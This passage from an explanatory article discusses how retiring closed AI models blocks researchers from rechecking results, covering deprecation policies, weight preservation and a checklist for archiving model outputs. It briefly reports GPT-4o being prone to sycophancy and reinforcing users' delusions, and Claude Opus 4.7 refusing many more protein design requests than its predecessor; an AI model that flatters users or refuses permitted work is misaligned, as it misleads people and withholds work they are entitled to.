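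Testers also lose the chance to ask an old version new questions. Until October 2026, they could easily have checked whether a different prompt made the June 2023 version of GPT-4 show its working again. That same month, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum for archived answers from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had shut down two years earlier, but nobody had replied by mid-November.

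In a crossed test, the tester can run the old model with the new system prompt only if that prompt becomes public before the company retires the model. If the company gives 60 days' notice of the retirement when it releases the new version, and the prompt becomes public three months after the release, the old model will no longer be available to test.

Once a version is retired, researchers also can't rerun it to explain puzzling results. They might have explained the September 3 step in the 2024 election study by running their old and new software on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshot, but Anthropic retired that snapshot on October 28, 2025. Researchers can still investigate why Claude Opus 4.7 refused many more protein design requests than Opus 4.6, because Anthropic does not expect to retire Opus 4.6 before February 5, 2027.

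Retirement also makes a company's explanation harder to check. Outsiders can test OpenAI's date for the start of the goblin habit only while GPT-5 is available, and OpenAI has scheduled its shutdown for December 11, 2026. After that, anyone without saved GPT-5 answers will have to take OpenAI's word for how the model behaved. This also hurts a company that has told the truth, because outsiders can't confirm its account.

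### Versions that developers could never pin

Deprecation notices don't cover every version that people used. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o had no shutdown date announced in advance, so only testers who were already collecting answers from ChatGPT could have saved a systematic set.

When announcing GPT-4o's February 2026 retirement from ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) wrote that nothing was changing in the API "at this time". The dated snapshots from 2024 stayed in the API, but OpenAI had already scheduled chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for ChatGPT's own version, for removal four days after GPT-4o left the app.

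Some users are still campaigning for GPT-4o. According to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, an article in Chinese from October 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group has asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. ITHome reported that OpenAI had not responded.

If OpenAI agreed, researchers would get something close to the model that ChatGPT used just before the April update. They could measure how sycophantic it already was, which would help show whether the update caused the problem or worsened it. To measure the change, they would also need the April model, which the coalition has not requested.

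### Why companies retire models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company retires models mainly because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available rise roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI told developers in an April 2026 email, copied into the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, that it was retiring models to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model. One developer replied that withdrawing models people had relied on for years did the opposite. Customers also lose the versions they have fine-tuned, because those shut down with the model they were based on.

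OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Petitioners quoted by ITHome objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The figure therefore probably understates how many people would have used GPT-4o if they could.

Safety is sometimes also a reason to retire a model. VentureBeat quoted a critic who considered GPT-4o unsafe because its training had made it prone to sycophancy and to reinforcing delusions. The critic saw the campaign to save it as a sign of the problem. OpenAI did not give this reason in its announcement. Safety is a reasonable argument for ending public access to a model, but researchers need sycophantic models to study sycophancy.

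Researchers object mainly that their results become impossible to check. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that research on a closed model expires when the model is retired. Wolfrath and colleagues add that peer review alone can last for much of the time a commercial model is available. Anthropic also lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retirement.

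The companies' reasons for retiring models apply much more strongly to keeping every model constantly available than to allowing occasional research access. Repeating a study may take only a few thousand requests. A company could load a retired version for a few days each year and run the questions researchers had submitted in the meantime. Keeping the old model working on current hardware would take engineers' time, but the company would not need to reserve servers for it all year.

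### Who keeps the weights, and who can use them

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the transcripts. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but that practical ways to preserve access were still missing.

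Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of "publicly released models" does not alone let outsiders test them. Anthropic could use the weights to bring a model back, which it hopes to do at some point. Even then, the model might not answer exactly as it used to, because Anthropic has not mentioned keeping the old filters, sampling code or servers. It is also unclear whether the promise covers a version that appeared in an app for four days and never had its own name.

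Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of the Claude app and, by request, through the API. Anthropic wrote in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant API access liberally but is not committing to do the same for every model. Researchers can therefore still put new questions to Opus 3, but not to Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's API.

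*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* proposes that companies let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and assure users of both. This would help most with comparisons that researchers plan soon after a release, but not with questions that come up years later. For work that must stay repeatable for longer, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models and depositing the weights alongside the paper. That is good advice for a medical study that could use any capable model, but it can't help someone who wants to know how ChatGPT changed.

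### What to save before shutdown

Once a closed model is retired, outsiders have only the answers they saved. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) presents two collections of model-written text and concentrates on closed models, because researchers can archive open ones whole and generate text from them later. The collections do not include the original GPT-3, which the paper describes as "probably lost forever".

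For each request, the tester should save:

- the whole prompt, including any system prompt
- the model name in the request, the name the API returned, and the company that hosted the model
- every setting, including those left at their defaults
- the date and time
- the complete raw answer, with any notice of a refusal, filter or length limit
- log probabilities, if the API returns them

Default settings are usually the best choice for an archive, because later models may not accept anything else. Claude models from version 4.7 onward, for instance, reject requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Answers collected at temperature zero could not be compared with answers from those models at the same setting.

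The cost is modest. Suppose a tester sends 500 prompts 20 times each and the answers average 400 tokens:

500 × 20 × 400 = 4,000,000 output tokens.

At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the answers cost $40. If the prompts average 300 tokens and input costs $2 per million, they add $6. Reasoning can cost more than the answers. If the model uses 1,200 tokens of reasoning before each answer, billed as output, the $40 becomes $160.

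Twenty runs per prompt can be split into two sets of ten, ideally collected about a week apart, to give later testers a noise floor they could not otherwise measure. For measuring an average rate, however, adding prompts helps more than adding repeats. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then 500 prompts with 20 runs each provide as much information as about 950 independent answers, while 2,000 prompts with five runs each provide as much as about 3,300 at the same cost. Since nobody knows which behavior will matter in two years, a broad set of prompts with a few repeats is probably the better archive, perhaps with 20 runs for a small number of important prompts.

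Log probabilities can show possible answers that repeated runs miss. If the model has a 3% chance of beginning an answer with "No", there is a 54% chance that none of 20 answers will begin that way. A saved log probability of −3.5 for "No" gives the 3% directly.

The tester should keep the raw text even after scoring it, because a later reader may want to score it differently. In his paper, Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then used his saved results to check how far the ranking could be trusted. When he resampled the prompts at random, the worst model stayed last 99% of the time, but the best stayed first only 68% of the time. Combining his test sessions in another, equally reasonable way changed the results for four of the eight models. He could run these checks without new answers, even though half the models were gone. But he had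 started saving raw outputs only partway through, so he had none for one model.

### What the saved GPT-4 answers can still show

Chen and colleagues published the answers from their 2023 comparison, so readers can still check whether the March version of GPT-4 recognized non-prime numbers mostly by their last digit. The answers also cover a few harder non-primes of the kind the critics used. If the March version called nearly all of those prime, the two teams' results agree.

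A reader could also resubmit the saved programs to LeetCode to check whether GPT-4 really became better at coding. The two versions wrote 26 and 35 correct programs. Depending on how many problems both versions solved, McNemar's test could give a z anywhere from 1.4, which could easily be chance, to 3.0, which is strong evidence of improvement.

Other questions can't be answered from the saved responses. The noise floor for most of the tasks is unknown, and a saved "[No]" doesn't show whether the model came close to answering "[Yes]". The archive also can't show how the June version would have responded to a reworded request for its working, or how either version would have done on several hundred of the harder non-primes.

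A reader can send the same 1,000 numbers to a current model and compare its answers with the saved ones, but the settings won't always match. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept. The old snapshots are gone, so nobody can collect new answers from them at the default temperature.
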